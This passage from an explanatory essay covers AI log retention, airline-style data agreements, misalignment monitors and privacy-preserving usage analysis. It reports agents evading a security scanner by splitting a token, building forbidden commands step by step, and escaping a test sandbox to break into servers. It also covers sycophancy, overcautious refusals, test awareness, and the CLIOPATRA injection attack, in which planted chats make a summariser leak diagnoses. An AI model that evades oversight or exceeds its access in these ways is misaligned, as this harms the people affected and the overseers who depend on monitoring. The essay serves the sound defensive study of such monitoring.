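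The two sides then disagreed over how much OpenAI should remove. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the news organisations (News Plaintiffs, 2026) say that OpenAI first delivered the sample with more than 19 billion redactions, an average of over a thousand per chat. Wang called the result unusable, and in January OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* calls the demand an invasion of privacy and says that the company has complied with the order.

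In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The plaintiffs' July motion for sanctions alleges that OpenAI kept deleting chats after the preservation order and misled the court about its ability to search its logs. OpenAI denied both allegations in August (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). The motion appears to be undecided. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 2 November that the parties were also still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could settle the main copyright question without a trial.

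Consumers' chats were much more exposed than business data. The News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI destroyed almost all of its API logs and told them it does not control the logs of ChatGPT's enterprise customers. If so, most of the evidence came from ordinary users, who had the least say over how long OpenAI kept their data.

In the copyright case, the chats went to the other side's lawyers and experts under restrictions. A court can also make logs public. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California ordered the release of ChatGPT conversations with the person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she allowed only narrow redactions, such as advice on making weapons. Victims, their families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI, which had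 failed to show that the US law on the privacy of stored communications applies to ChatGPT. The case was unusual because the press had already published many of the conversations and no one in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest. But the question of whether the stored communications law applies could come up in any suit over a chatbot's logs.

The permission that lets safety analysts read chats can also weaken a user's position in court. Mondaq describes a criminal case from February 2026 in which a judge held that lawyer-client privilege did not cover documents the defendant had made with a public AI tool, partly because the tool's privacy policy allowed the provider to collect and use what people typed.

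A company deciding how long to keep its traces has to weigh what it might learn about safety against the fairly predictable legal risk of keeping them. Its lawyers will often prefer early deletion. Once a lawsuit begins, the company may have to stop deleting relevant records, but it keeps them for the court, and its safety analysts gain no new right to study them.

### How airlines settled the question

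Airlines had fewer parties to satisfy. The airline operates the aircraft and holds the recordings, the manufacturer normally needs the airline's permission to see them, and the passengers do not appear in them. The main conflict was with the pilots, who had unions to negotiate for them. At American airlines with a pilots' union, the company and the union usually sign an agreement that specifies who may see the data, what they may use it for and when the gatekeeper may contact a crew.

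In the European Union, airlines must run flight data monitoring on aeroplanes above 27 tonnes, and the law requires the programme to be non-punitive. Under guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, management and crew representatives should sign a written procedure that states the programme's aim, restricts access to people authorised by job title, and sets out how long the airline will keep the data. The procedure also covers how to ask a crew for an explanation without exposing them, and when the airline may lift confidentiality, for example after gross negligence. Crew representatives help to assess the data, so they can check whether the airline keeps to the agreement.

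AI companies could easily copy the limits on access and purpose, and Anthropic's approved reviewers and unalterable access log are a partial version. But an airline that wants to use flight data for a new purpose has to renegotiate with the union, while Anthropic wrote its rules alone and can change them without anyone's agreement, as customers with zero data retention found in June.

Large business customers do have bargaining power. The negotiations over the 30-day rule were probably the closest AI has come to an airline agreement, and as in those agreements, the operator keeps the detailed data. But US airlines also send the FAA aggregate figures and report what they have corrected. Anthropic's published description of its new system mentions no similar requirement for customers. A contract could require each customer to review its own traces and send the developer a count of failures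 by type, with the private content removed. The developer could then notice that many clinics' agents were cancelling the wrong appointments, without reading any patient's messages.

Consumers have nobody to negotiate for them, and the developer uses their data for enforcement as well as for learning. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. Not all the bans came from reading conversations, as some rules concern which countries the service covers. Still, an AI company could hardly promise, as an airline does, to keep monitoring data out of enforcement altogether, because some chatbot users are criminals looking for help, whereas pilots very rarely try to misuse the aircraft. The company could separate learning from enforcement by giving the analysts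 who study the model's mistakes no power over accounts, and by listing in advance the few kinds of serious misuse they must report.

Flight data involves no one in the position of the patient's brother. He has signed no contract and has no union to represent him, so he depends on data protection law and the regulators who enforce it.

The airline arrangement also gives limited protection against lawsuits, because the American rule restricts how the FAA may use flight data but doesn't cover private plaintiffs. After a crash near Cali, Colombia, a federal court in Florida ruled in 1997 that pilots' confidential safety reports had some protection from plaintiffs. But in 2008 a court in Kentucky refused to protect similar reports in a suit over a crash at Lexington. An AI company that copied the airlines' agreements would still need legislation to keep its safety records out of court.

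The arrangement fits internal agents best. The employer holds the whole trace, the people recorded in it are a known group of staff, and in many European companies those staff already have elected representatives. A bank and its works council could sign the European procedure with few changes, choose a gatekeeper they both trust, and agree that a record of a programmer's forty hasty approvals will be used to improve the approval screen, not to assess her performance.

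## Finding safety problems in the logs

Suppose the bank and its works council have signed their agreement, and an analyst may now read the coding agent's traces. There could be millions, nearly all uneventful, and some will run to thousands of steps. Airline software can compare each flight with numerical limits, but few limits on an agent's behaviour are numerical. To check a limit such as "Do not delete anything the user still needs", a program must work out what the user asked for and what the files were.

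Monitors therefore do most of this reading. They are programs, usually AI models themselves, that flag traces which may show a problem. Companies use them both to check for known problems, as airline software checks for exceedances, and to search for problems nobody has defined, much as an airline watches for shifts in its approach speeds. Checks for known problems are easier to automate and test, but they miss problems nobody thought to look for.

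### Seven steps from question to finding

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and six other organisations, sets out a procedure based on current practice.

| Step | What it produces | Common error |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | A broad question, such as whether a test result can be trusted | Ignoring how the logs arose, including the agent's instructions and tools |
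| 2. Prepare the database | A searchable set of traces in one format | Leaving in runs that broke off early |
| 3. Explore the logs | Notes on patterns that recur | Skipping the reading, or treating a few striking traces as proof |
| 4. Refine the question | A narrow question and the signals that would answer it | Keeping a question too vague to check, such as "why did the agent fail?" |
| 5. Develop the monitor | A program with a written definition of each category | Naming the categories without defining them |
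| 6. Validate the monitor | Measured error rates | Reviewing only the traces it flagged |
| 7. Use the results | A repair, or a statistical finding | Picking the examples that suit a conclusion |

In the guide's own example, researchers gave AI agents 40 hacking puzzles from a benchmark called Cybench, in which the agent has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. The scores were unexpectedly low. When the researchers read some of the traces, they found agents stopping halfway or declining to take key steps, often calling them "too dangerous". If many agents had done this, the scores would understate their skill.

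The researchers first searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which found a few cases but missed others because different models refuse in different words. They then wrote instructions for an AI monitor to sort traces into four categories: no refusal, partial refusal while still making progress, avoiding the task without openly refusing, and persistent refusal. The monitor had to read each trace to the end, since an agent that refuses at first may comply later.

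In early trials on ten or twenty traces, the monitor sometimes continued the hacking puzzle instead of grading the agent's attempt, so the researchers reworded its instructions. They then tested it on 400 traces that a researcher had labelled by hand, and it chose the right category 99.0% of the time. The test also showed that some agents had abandoned a puzzle after claiming it was unsolvable, so the researchers widened their definition of indirect refusal to include this. The guide names GPT-5 as the monitor but gives the score for Sonnet 4, a different company's model, so it is unclear which model achieved it. This matters because the guide advises validating a monitor again whenever its underlying model changes.

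The result was a count of refusals for each model. The researchers could then rerun the puzzles that agents had refused, or test whether refusals explained the failures.

A similar analysis had a larger effect on the results of a customer service test. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, in which agents answer simulated airline customers. They looked closely at the tasks that nearly every agent failed and found that 25 of the test's 50 tasks were faulty. In some, the official answer contradicted the policy the agent had been told to follow. The test is usually scored by the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all five attempts. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

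Kirgis and colleagues then used a monitor to check 13 of the sound tasks for cases where a persistent customer talked the agent into an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Thirteen tasks is a small sample, but an airline choosing between the two models would want to know about a gap that size.

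### Checking for known problems

Some checks need no AI. A simple program can search every tool result for "permission denied" or "command not found". UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes a free tool that runs such checks on thousands of traces in parallel. The tool comes with ready-made monitors for refusals, failed commands and signs that a model has detected that it is being tested.

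Other problems become visible only across many steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A security scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. The agent then split the token into two pieces, disguised them, and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never processed the whole token. Each step could look acceptable on its own. The agent stated in its reasoning that it was trying to get round the scanner, so a monitor reading the full trace would have had a good chance of catching the evasion.

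AI models tend to overlook details in the middle of long texts, so they may miss problems when they read full traces. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* suggests dividing long traces into smaller parts. That works well for finding a failed command, but it could put the two halves of the token in different parts. A company will probably need both kinds of monitor.

OpenAI has published useful figures on monitoring the coding agents its own staff use. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports them as of March. The monitor, built on the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model, checks the whole trace, including the agent's written reasoning, for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's security and compliance rules. Within 30 minutes of a session ending, it assigns a category and severity level, and sends suspicious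 cases to people for review.

The monitor processed tens of millions of traces in five months. About 1,000 conversations, at most one in 10,000, triggered a moderate-severity alert, and many of these were tests by OpenAI's staff. No real conversation reached the highest level, which is for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, in which a model works towards hidden aims of its own.

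These are counts of alerts, so they give only a rough idea of how often the agents misbehaved. Some of the 1,000 may have been false alarms, and the monitor may have missed other cases. OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses cases in ordinary use. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported, as well as some they had not. But the reported cases were probably among the easier ones to detect, since somebody had already noticed them.

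One alert concerned an agent that received the error "Access is denied" and tried several ways round it, including building a forbidden command in small steps so that no single step looked suspicious. It eventually switched to a permitted method. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged the agent to try such workarounds, so it rewrote the instructions. Similar cases became less frequent but did not stop.

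Monitors also miss problems wherever they aren't running. In March, less than 0.1% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic was unmonitored, mostly in unusual or local setups, but with tens of millions of runs, that could still mean thousands of unmonitored runs. A larger gap appeared in July, when agents escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for those tests, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that by November the company was monitoring its frontier models in all internal deployments that use tools.

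### Searching for problems nobody has defined

An analyst looking for unknown problems needs a way to choose which conversations to read first. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI tried starting with ChatGPT conversations in which the user becomes more frustrated, upset or discouraged. AI models search for these among past conversations from users whose settings allow it. Without being told which faults to expect, the models then consider whether ChatGPT did something that might have caused the change, describe what went wrong and quote the evidence. They also group similar cases to reveal patterns.

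Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Sheahan does not give the rates for either group. If 1% of other conversations contained a violation, about 2% of these would, so mood would narrow the search only a little and finding violations would depend mostly on the diagnosis.

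The method found some faults that a tester might not have thought of. A user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data but did not make clear whether to delete certain cells or entire rows. ChatGPT wrote a macro that deleted entire rows, and the user reported losing all their data. In another conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background and deliver a result later, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. In a third, it ended eight replies in a row with the same offer of further help. A monitor that read each reply separately would have had nothing to flag, because one such offer is harmless.

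Sheahan tested the method on conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and it found differences that users and OpenAI's tests had already identified, such as GPT-5's less friendly tone. Sheahan also had several models rate the severity of each problem from 0 (none) to 7 (most severe) and compared their ratings with those of human experts. GPT-5 did better than o3, which did better than o1, at both judging severity and detecting real problems. OpenAI had released o1 only about a year earlier, so this kind of search had probably just become practical.

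The search can miss bad answers that please the user. The GPT-4o update that flattered people excessively in 2025 would have put many of them in a better mood. The search can also miss harm to other people. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT helped a user with a plan to make a girl cry. The search found the conversation because the user became anxious while waiting for her reply, and nothing in the conversation showed how she felt.

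Many agent runs have no user whose mood analysts could follow. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* suggests other places to start. An agent that finishes in suspiciously few steps may have found a shortcut, and one that solves hard tasks but fails easy ones may have a broken tool. Analysts can also ask an AI model what changed across all the traces after a certain date, or give a monitor an "other" category for cases that fit none of its definitions. These methods show where something is unusual, but a person still has to find out why.

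Once someone describes a new problem, monitors can start checking for it. OpenAI did this with a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows the whole trace and can stop the session. It restored limited access only after trying out the new system.

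### Why most alarms are false

Serious problems are usually rare, so even a very accurate monitor is hard to use. Suppose a company's coding agents complete 10 million runs, and in 100 of them the agent deletes something the user needed. A monitor that catches 90% of these bad runs and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others would flag 90 bad runs and about 10,000 others. If a second check of the flagged runs keeps 90% of the true cases and 1% of the false ones, 81 true cases and about 100 false ones remain.

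| | Bad runs | Harmless runs | Total | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the monitor | 90 | about 10,000 | about 10,090 | 0.9% |
| Left after the second check | 81 | about 100 | about 181 | 45% |

The monitor rarely misjudges a run, but fewer than one in 100 of its alarms are real because there are about 100,000 harmless runs for every bad one. If bad runs were ten times as common, about 8% of its alarms would be real.

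Kirgis and colleagues advise analysts looking for rare events, such as an agent deleting a database, to focus on missing as few as possible, because people can easily weed out false alarms by hand. That is sensible for a few thousand traces, but at five minutes each, the 10,090 runs flagged here by the first check would take one person about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks. Reviewing only the 181 that the second check also flags would take about 15 hours. However, the second check misses nine bad runs that the first one caught, so together they miss 19 of the 100.

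The second check helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the monitor often mistakes a routine clean-up of temporary files for a harmful deletion, a similar model with similar instructions may well make the same mistake. If the second check kept 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 2,080 runs would remain, and only 4% of them would be bad. The second check would work better if it used evidence that the first didn't have, such as whether the user later restored the files from a backup.

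OpenAI's current system works on this principle, with up to four stages. First, programs called activation probes, which need little computing power, look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. They catch as much as possible but raise false alarms as a result, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, another stage compares the trace with outside evidence, such as network logs, before deciding whether to alert a person. For the coding agents used by OpenAI's staff, the system starts with the reviewer, which now checks them at the end of each turn.

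The reviewer also receives a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag, which gives the later stages a chance to find problems that the probes cannot recognise. Diario TI reports that OpenAI is still testing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

Cases that pass every stage are still only suspicions. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for businesses that build on its models, describes a flag as a reason to review the agent's actions, not proof that the agent disobeyed. The monitor works after the event, so stopping a conversation does not undo the agent's earlier actions. OpenAI's staff do not routinely review these customers' flagged cases, so the customers have to investigate. Alerts for customers with zero data retention may not give a reason, so those customers depend on their own records.

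### Testing a monitor against human judgement

The company has to estimate what share of bad runs a monitor catches (90%, for example) by having people read some of the traces the monitor has labelled and comparing their labels with the monitor's.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* recommends choosing these traces deliberately. The sample should include every category the monitor uses, cases that were hard for it to classify, successful and failed tasks, and traces it did not flag. The readers should not see the monitor's verdicts or know what result the researchers expect. One careful reader is enough for a factual question, such as whether the agent deleted a folder. Whether the deletion was reckless is a matter of judgement, so several people should label the trace separately. If they disagree, the researchers may need to rewrite their definition of "reckless".

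Two measures summarise the comparison. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are actually bad, and recall is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags. Researchers often combine them into an F1 score between 0 and 1, which is low if either measure is low. In the deletion example, the first monitor's recall is 90% and its precision is 0.9%.

A high F1 score can be misleading when the sample contains a far higher share of bad runs than ordinary use does. The deletion monitor would score about 0.95, with almost no false alarms, on 100 bad runs and 100 harmless ones, but less than 0.02 on the full 10 million runs. A hundred harmless runs are also far too few to measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, since it would take about 10,000 to produce ten false alarms. Sheahan used a test set with a higher share of bad behaviour than real traffic. The F1 scores are good evidence that GPT-5 is a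 better judge than o1, but they do not measure how many alarms would be false in daily use.

Researchers should also keep some labelled traces aside until the monitor is finished, as Kirgis and colleagues advise. The refusal study did not follow this advice strictly. It used mistakes on its labelled traces to improve a definition and then tested the revised definition on the same traces, so any improvement may look larger than it was.

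For very rare problems, a company may not have enough bad runs to test a monitor on. It can first run a broad monitor, such as one that flags every deletion, and ask people to pick out the harmful cases. It can also write artificial cases or replay past failures, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. However, the set was small, and an agent does not always repeat its behaviour in a replay. Such tests also cover only known failures. It is harder to estimate how many problems a monitor has missed in ordinary use.

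Human labels can expose weaknesses in AI monitors. Monitors sometimes report things that are not in the trace, so the AISI researchers suggest making them cite the relevant lines. Monitors can also favour text written by themselves or by similar models, which is a concern when a company uses its newest model to watch agents built on the same model. Running monitors based on different models, and having people read the traces where the monitors disagree, should reduce this risk.

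Models may behave differently when they detect monitoring or testing, so test results may not carry over to ordinary use. OpenAI leaves its models' reward unchanged when an alert occurs during training, to avoid teaching them to hide misbehaviour.

Even when a monitor has been validated, a change in its alerts from one month to the next can have several causes. If alerts about deleted files double after an update, the new model may be more careless, but staff may also have given it more clean-up work, or the company may have changed the monitor. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a way to separate some of these causes. The company takes a fixed set of past conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue from the same point. For coding agents, another AI model simulates the tools' replies, using a saved copy of the files and the original results. If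 the new model still deletes more files than the old one when both start from the same requests, a change in the staff's work cannot be the reason.

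## Studying logs without exposing users

A company can test a monitor only if people read some of the traces it has labelled, and most users never expected a stranger to read theirs. Deleting names from the traces first gives weak protection. In December 2025 Anthropic published interviews with 1,250 professionals about how they use AI, with some details removed. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that mentioned published work. AI agents with web search matched six of the 24 to specific publications, including single-author theses that identified the interviewee. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than half a dollar. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that it had removed details as a courtesy. Most users of a coding agent have not agreed to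 such a release, and a trace can describe their project in just as much detail.

A safer approach is to have a model read the conversations and to show people only summaries of large groups.

### How Anthropic Insights works

In 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, a tool for studying logs without exposing users, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain its design in *Clio*. Suppose that in one conversation a woman names the bakery where she lost her job and asks for help writing to her landlord.

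1. Researchers choose a sample of conversations and write a fixed set of questions, such as "What task is the user working on?"
2. Claude reads each conversation and answers the questions, under instructions to leave out private details. Here it might write, "The user wants a letter asking a landlord for more time to pay rent."
3. Software tallies the answers to multiple-choice questions. It converts each free-text answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then groups the ones that are close together.
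4. The software drops any group that contains too few conversations or too few accounts. One person who writes a hundred similar letters therefore doesn't make a group.
5. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, such as "Drafting letters about late rent", again without private details.
6. A model grades each description for privacy, and the software removes those that fail.

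The researchers see the descriptions, the size of each group and the tallies. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the tool on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they already knew. It put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a separate test on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final descriptions, although nobody was trying to make the tool leak any.

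The fourth step protects people but hides rare failures. Suppose that once in every 100,000 runs, an agent deletes a file the user needed. A sample of 250,000 runs would contain two or three cases, and the software would either drop them or put them in a larger group about tidying up folders. Tamkin and colleagues accept that the tool cannot find rare events, however serious. The tool is suited to finding common faults that nobody has thought to look for.

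### A separate version that can identify accounts

Anthropic also uses a version of the tool without the minimum group size and the final privacy check to enforce its rules and improve its safeguards. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms that staff can link this version's results to individual accounts, and that only a few authorised people can see them. In one case, the tool grouped conversations from many accounts, all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them.

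Research and enforcement need different rules. Someone studying how often Claude gives bad tax advice doesn't need names, so the company can remove them and share the results more widely. An investigator has to find the account, and showing only groups above a minimum size would hide an offender who works alone, so the main protection must come from limiting who can see the data. Mistakes in enforcement also do more harm. A conversation placed in the wrong group barely changes a percentage in a study, but it could lose an innocent user their account. Anthropic therefore does not ban accounts automatically because of how their conversations were grouped.

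Anthropic's arrangement is almost the reverse of an airline's, where the gatekeeper contacts the pilot to learn what happened rather than to punish. A researcher who finds a puzzling pattern cannot ask the users about it, while log analysis that can be traced to a person may lead to a ban. The two uses are also connected, because Anthropic passes group-level results to its enforcement team when a research run finds violations.

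### Outside researchers choose the questions

In February 2026 Anthropic began a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the terms. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May.

| Partner | Data | Subject | Share of groups Anthropic redacted or removed | Share of conversations affected |
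|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford University | Claude.ai | How people work with AI | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| University of Oxford | Claude.ai | How people feel while using AI | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR, which evaluates advanced AI models | Claude Code, a coding agent | How much time coding agents save | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The partners wrote the questions, tested them on WildChat (a public collection of chatbot conversations), and received the grouped results. None of them saw raw text. The pilot excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, whose contracts usually restrict such use. METR's data came from consumers who had allowed Anthropic to use their conversations to improve its models. It covered the periods before and after the release of a new Claude model so that METR could compare usage.

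Anthropic's staff read every group description before sharing it. They passed on most evidence of misuse and withheld descriptions of how users had got around the safeguards. The percentages in the table exclude one Oxford question, which Anthropic removed entirely because it suspected that bad wording had produced misleading groups.

The contracts let Anthropic review the partners' work on four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The partners could publish unflattering findings. This gave them real control over questions and conclusions, but less over the evidence, because Anthropic had the final say on what data to share. It also paid for the runs and chose groups it already knew and trusted.

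The results include figures that outsiders could not have obtained before. In the Stanford study, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that 49.7% of conversations contained some friction, such as a misunderstood request, and that users tried to recover in 78.7% of those. Anthropic published the grouped data from all three studies so that other researchers can reanalyse it.

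Before publication, Anthropic gave the data to privacy specialists at Imperial College London. They had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users or otherwise break the company's privacy standard, which also covers small groups and organisations. According to Anthropic, the specialists identified nobody and found no violation. They linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated distinctive wording from the software. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy breach, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to raise the minimum group size substantially. The audit is good evidence that the standard holds against an outsider who has only the published data, but it did not test what happens when somebody tampers with the conversations beforehand.

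### The CLIOPATRA attack

*Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) studies that kind of tampering. The attacker knows a little about the target, such as age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the diagnosis. The attacker plants chats that resemble the target's, so that the tool groups them with the target's. The planted chats bring the group up to the minimum size and contain instructions that steer the model into mentioning the diagnosis in its description of the group. The attacker then reads the published description.

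The researchers attacked a local copy of Anthropic's system. They filled it with 1,000 chats from WildChat, added artificial medical chats as targets, and attacked 100 of these targets one at a time. The attack recovered medical histories from up to 65% of targets, and nearly 100% of its answers were correct.

That figure comes from a copy running on Qwen, a family of open-weight models. With Claude models, the attack produced an answer for only 17 of the 100 targets, though all 17 were correct. A version that used another model to interpret the descriptions, and guessed when they revealed nothing, got 39 right. Guessing from age, gender and symptom alone got 22 right.

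The attack also became much less effective with more conversations. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the copy running on Claude revealed 26 of 100 diagnoses in a set of 1,000 chats, but only two of 100 in a set of 100,000. The pilot's samples were even larger. Still, it would be a serious breach if a stranger could learn two people's diagnoses with near certainty.

The most worrying result for Anthropic's design is that its final privacy check flagged none of 163 descriptions from which Annamalai and colleagues had extracted a diagnosis. More than half received the top privacy score, often because the model treated age, gender and symptoms as too general to identify anyone. In another test, the researchers extracted secret access keys from 56 of 100 artificial coding chats, although the users in those chats had asked the assistant to repeat the key exactly.

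Anthropic accepts that someone could plant conversations but thinks it is too difficult to be worth the effort. It publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, so an outsider would not know when to plant conversations or what question they would have to influence. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in the random sample and get past human reviewers, which the local copy did not have.

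Annamalai and colleagues reply that the pilot weakens this argument because a participating researcher, or a friend of one, could know the study's design and plant chats to suit it. Anthropic considered outsiders who plant chats and researchers who design a malicious study, but not someone who does both. Against such a person, the system's privacy would depend on how hard it is to insert enough conversations, possibly millions. Annamalai and colleagues cite reports that malicious users already operate at that scale. They also built a version of the attack that disguises the diagnosis as a harmless request for a paper on a disease, which a human reviewer could easily miss.

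Random sampling is probably Anthropic's best defence. If a study takes one conversation in 1,000, an attacker who needs 49 planted chats in the sample must plant about 49,000. Planting more chats doesn't raise the one-in-1,000 chance that the sample includes the target's chat, so the attack is a poor way to expose one chosen person. An attacker willing to expose anyone could try many targets at once, but Annamalai and colleagues have not tested whether that works.

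In *Research highlight*, Ted, a privacy consultant, criticises Anthropic for presenting the tool as private by design when much of the protection may come from sampling and restricted access to the results. Ted adds that stronger mathematical guarantees might be unnecessary if the results stay inside the company, but the pilot's results are public.

### Hidden counts and differential privacy

A minimum group size can also fail without any attack. Suppose a group contains 100 conversations and researchers classify each one by how frustrated the user was. The published table lists 70% as "low" and 29% as "medium", and omits "high" because too few conversations fell into it. Anyone can subtract and find that one was "high".

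Anthropic knows about this and counts it as a harm only if it helps to reveal something about an identifiable person. Revealing that one unnamed user was frustrated does little harm. But if the question were whether the user had a criminal record, and a reader already knew who most of the 100 people were, the missing number could matter a great deal.

Differential privacy prevents this kind of subtraction by adding random noise to the results. In the simplest version, the software adds a small random number to each count before publishing it. The table might then show 71, 28 and 2, and a reader could not tell whether the last category contained one person, three or none.

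The guarantee compares two versions of the data that are identical except that one includes a particular conversation. For every possible set of published results, the following must hold, and it must also hold with the two versions swapped:

P(results with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(results without it) + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. At ε = 0.04, including the conversation can make any result at most about 4% more likely. At ε = 5, it can make a result up to about 148 times as likely, and at ε = 25, up to about 72 billion times as likely, which is almost no formal protection. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which these limits fail. The guarantee does not depend on a model following instructions, so it holds whatever else an attacker knows and however many chats they plant.

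Adding noise makes counts less accurate. At ε = 1, a common form of noise leaves a count within two of its true value about 93% of the time. An error that small hardly matters in a count of 10,000, but it can reduce a count of one to zero.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system like Clio with this guarantee. The system adds noise when it forms the groups and when it measures their size. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the descriptions receives only the most common keywords, not the conversations or their summaries, so an instruction planted in a conversation cannot pass directly into a description.

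Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by a version without privacy protection also appeared in Urania's descriptions. The score fell from 0.723 out of 1 at their weakest privacy setting to 0.078 at their strongest, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Adding up ε across the parts of the system gives a total of about 17 for the weakest setting and 5 for the strongest, so even the strongest provided a fairly loose privacy guarantee. An AI judge rated the remaining descriptions no worse than the unprotected ones, but gave both kinds less than 1.4 out of 5 on average.

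Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania, using a list of diseases as the keywords to give the attacker the best chance. At ε = 25, with Claude models, 48% of the attacker's answers were correct, compared with 100% against Clio. Noise therefore helped even at a level where the formal privacy guarantee is almost meaningless. At ε = 50, the attack on the Qwen version was again correct whenever it gave an answer.

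Much stronger protection is practical when the sample is large enough. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, used Urania to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations about creating and editing images. With a total ε of at most 0.04, they could still describe about 800 groups, from floor plans to restaurant menus. They say noise prevented precise comparisons of some measures, such as request length and wording.

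The guarantee in both studies covers one conversation, not one person. If someone discusses the same illness in 30 conversations, their combined ε could be 30 times as large, or 1.2 in the Gemini study. The guarantee also covers only what the company publishes, so it does not stop employees from opening the original logs. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a system that addresses this by running the analysis inside sealed hardware, where even the operator cannot inspect individual conversations.

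Safety analysts often need to combine facts, for example to learn which tool was in use when a certain failure occurred, but Urania's groups do not show such combinations. In *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) start from the analysts' questions, sort each conversation under several headings, and release an artificial table with similar statistics. On WildChat data, their method was 12.7 percentage points more accurate on factual questions than the best alternative tested. It still performed poorly on questions about long conversations that move from topic to topic, which is a drawback for agent traces.

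Differential privacy makes the results of an analysis nearly the same whether or not any one conversation is in the data. It therefore hides a disastrous failure that happened only once, just as it hides one user's illness. No improvement in the method will change this. To find such failures, companies still need monitors and a few people with permission to read what the monitors flag.

### Wrong answers that nobody can check

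Anthropic (2026) warned when it announced the pilot that a badly worded question can put conversations into categories that misrepresent them, and that these errors are hard to catch because, to protect privacy, nobody can read the original conversations.

Questions that force an answer are especially risky. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of asking Claude for each user's attitude to running. If a user has only asked for book recommendations, Claude may conclude that they dislike running because they prefer to sit down. Claude will also criticise a conversation in which the assistant behaved well if the question requires it to name a fault.

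Suppose 2% of 250,000 conversations contain a real fault. If every answer to "What did the assistant do wrong?" must name a fault, the results will contain 5,000 real faults and 245,000 invented or trivial ones. Anthropic recommends adding an option such as "nothing notable", or first using a separate program to select suspicious conversations. These measures help a great deal, but real faults are rare enough that false ones could still outnumber them.

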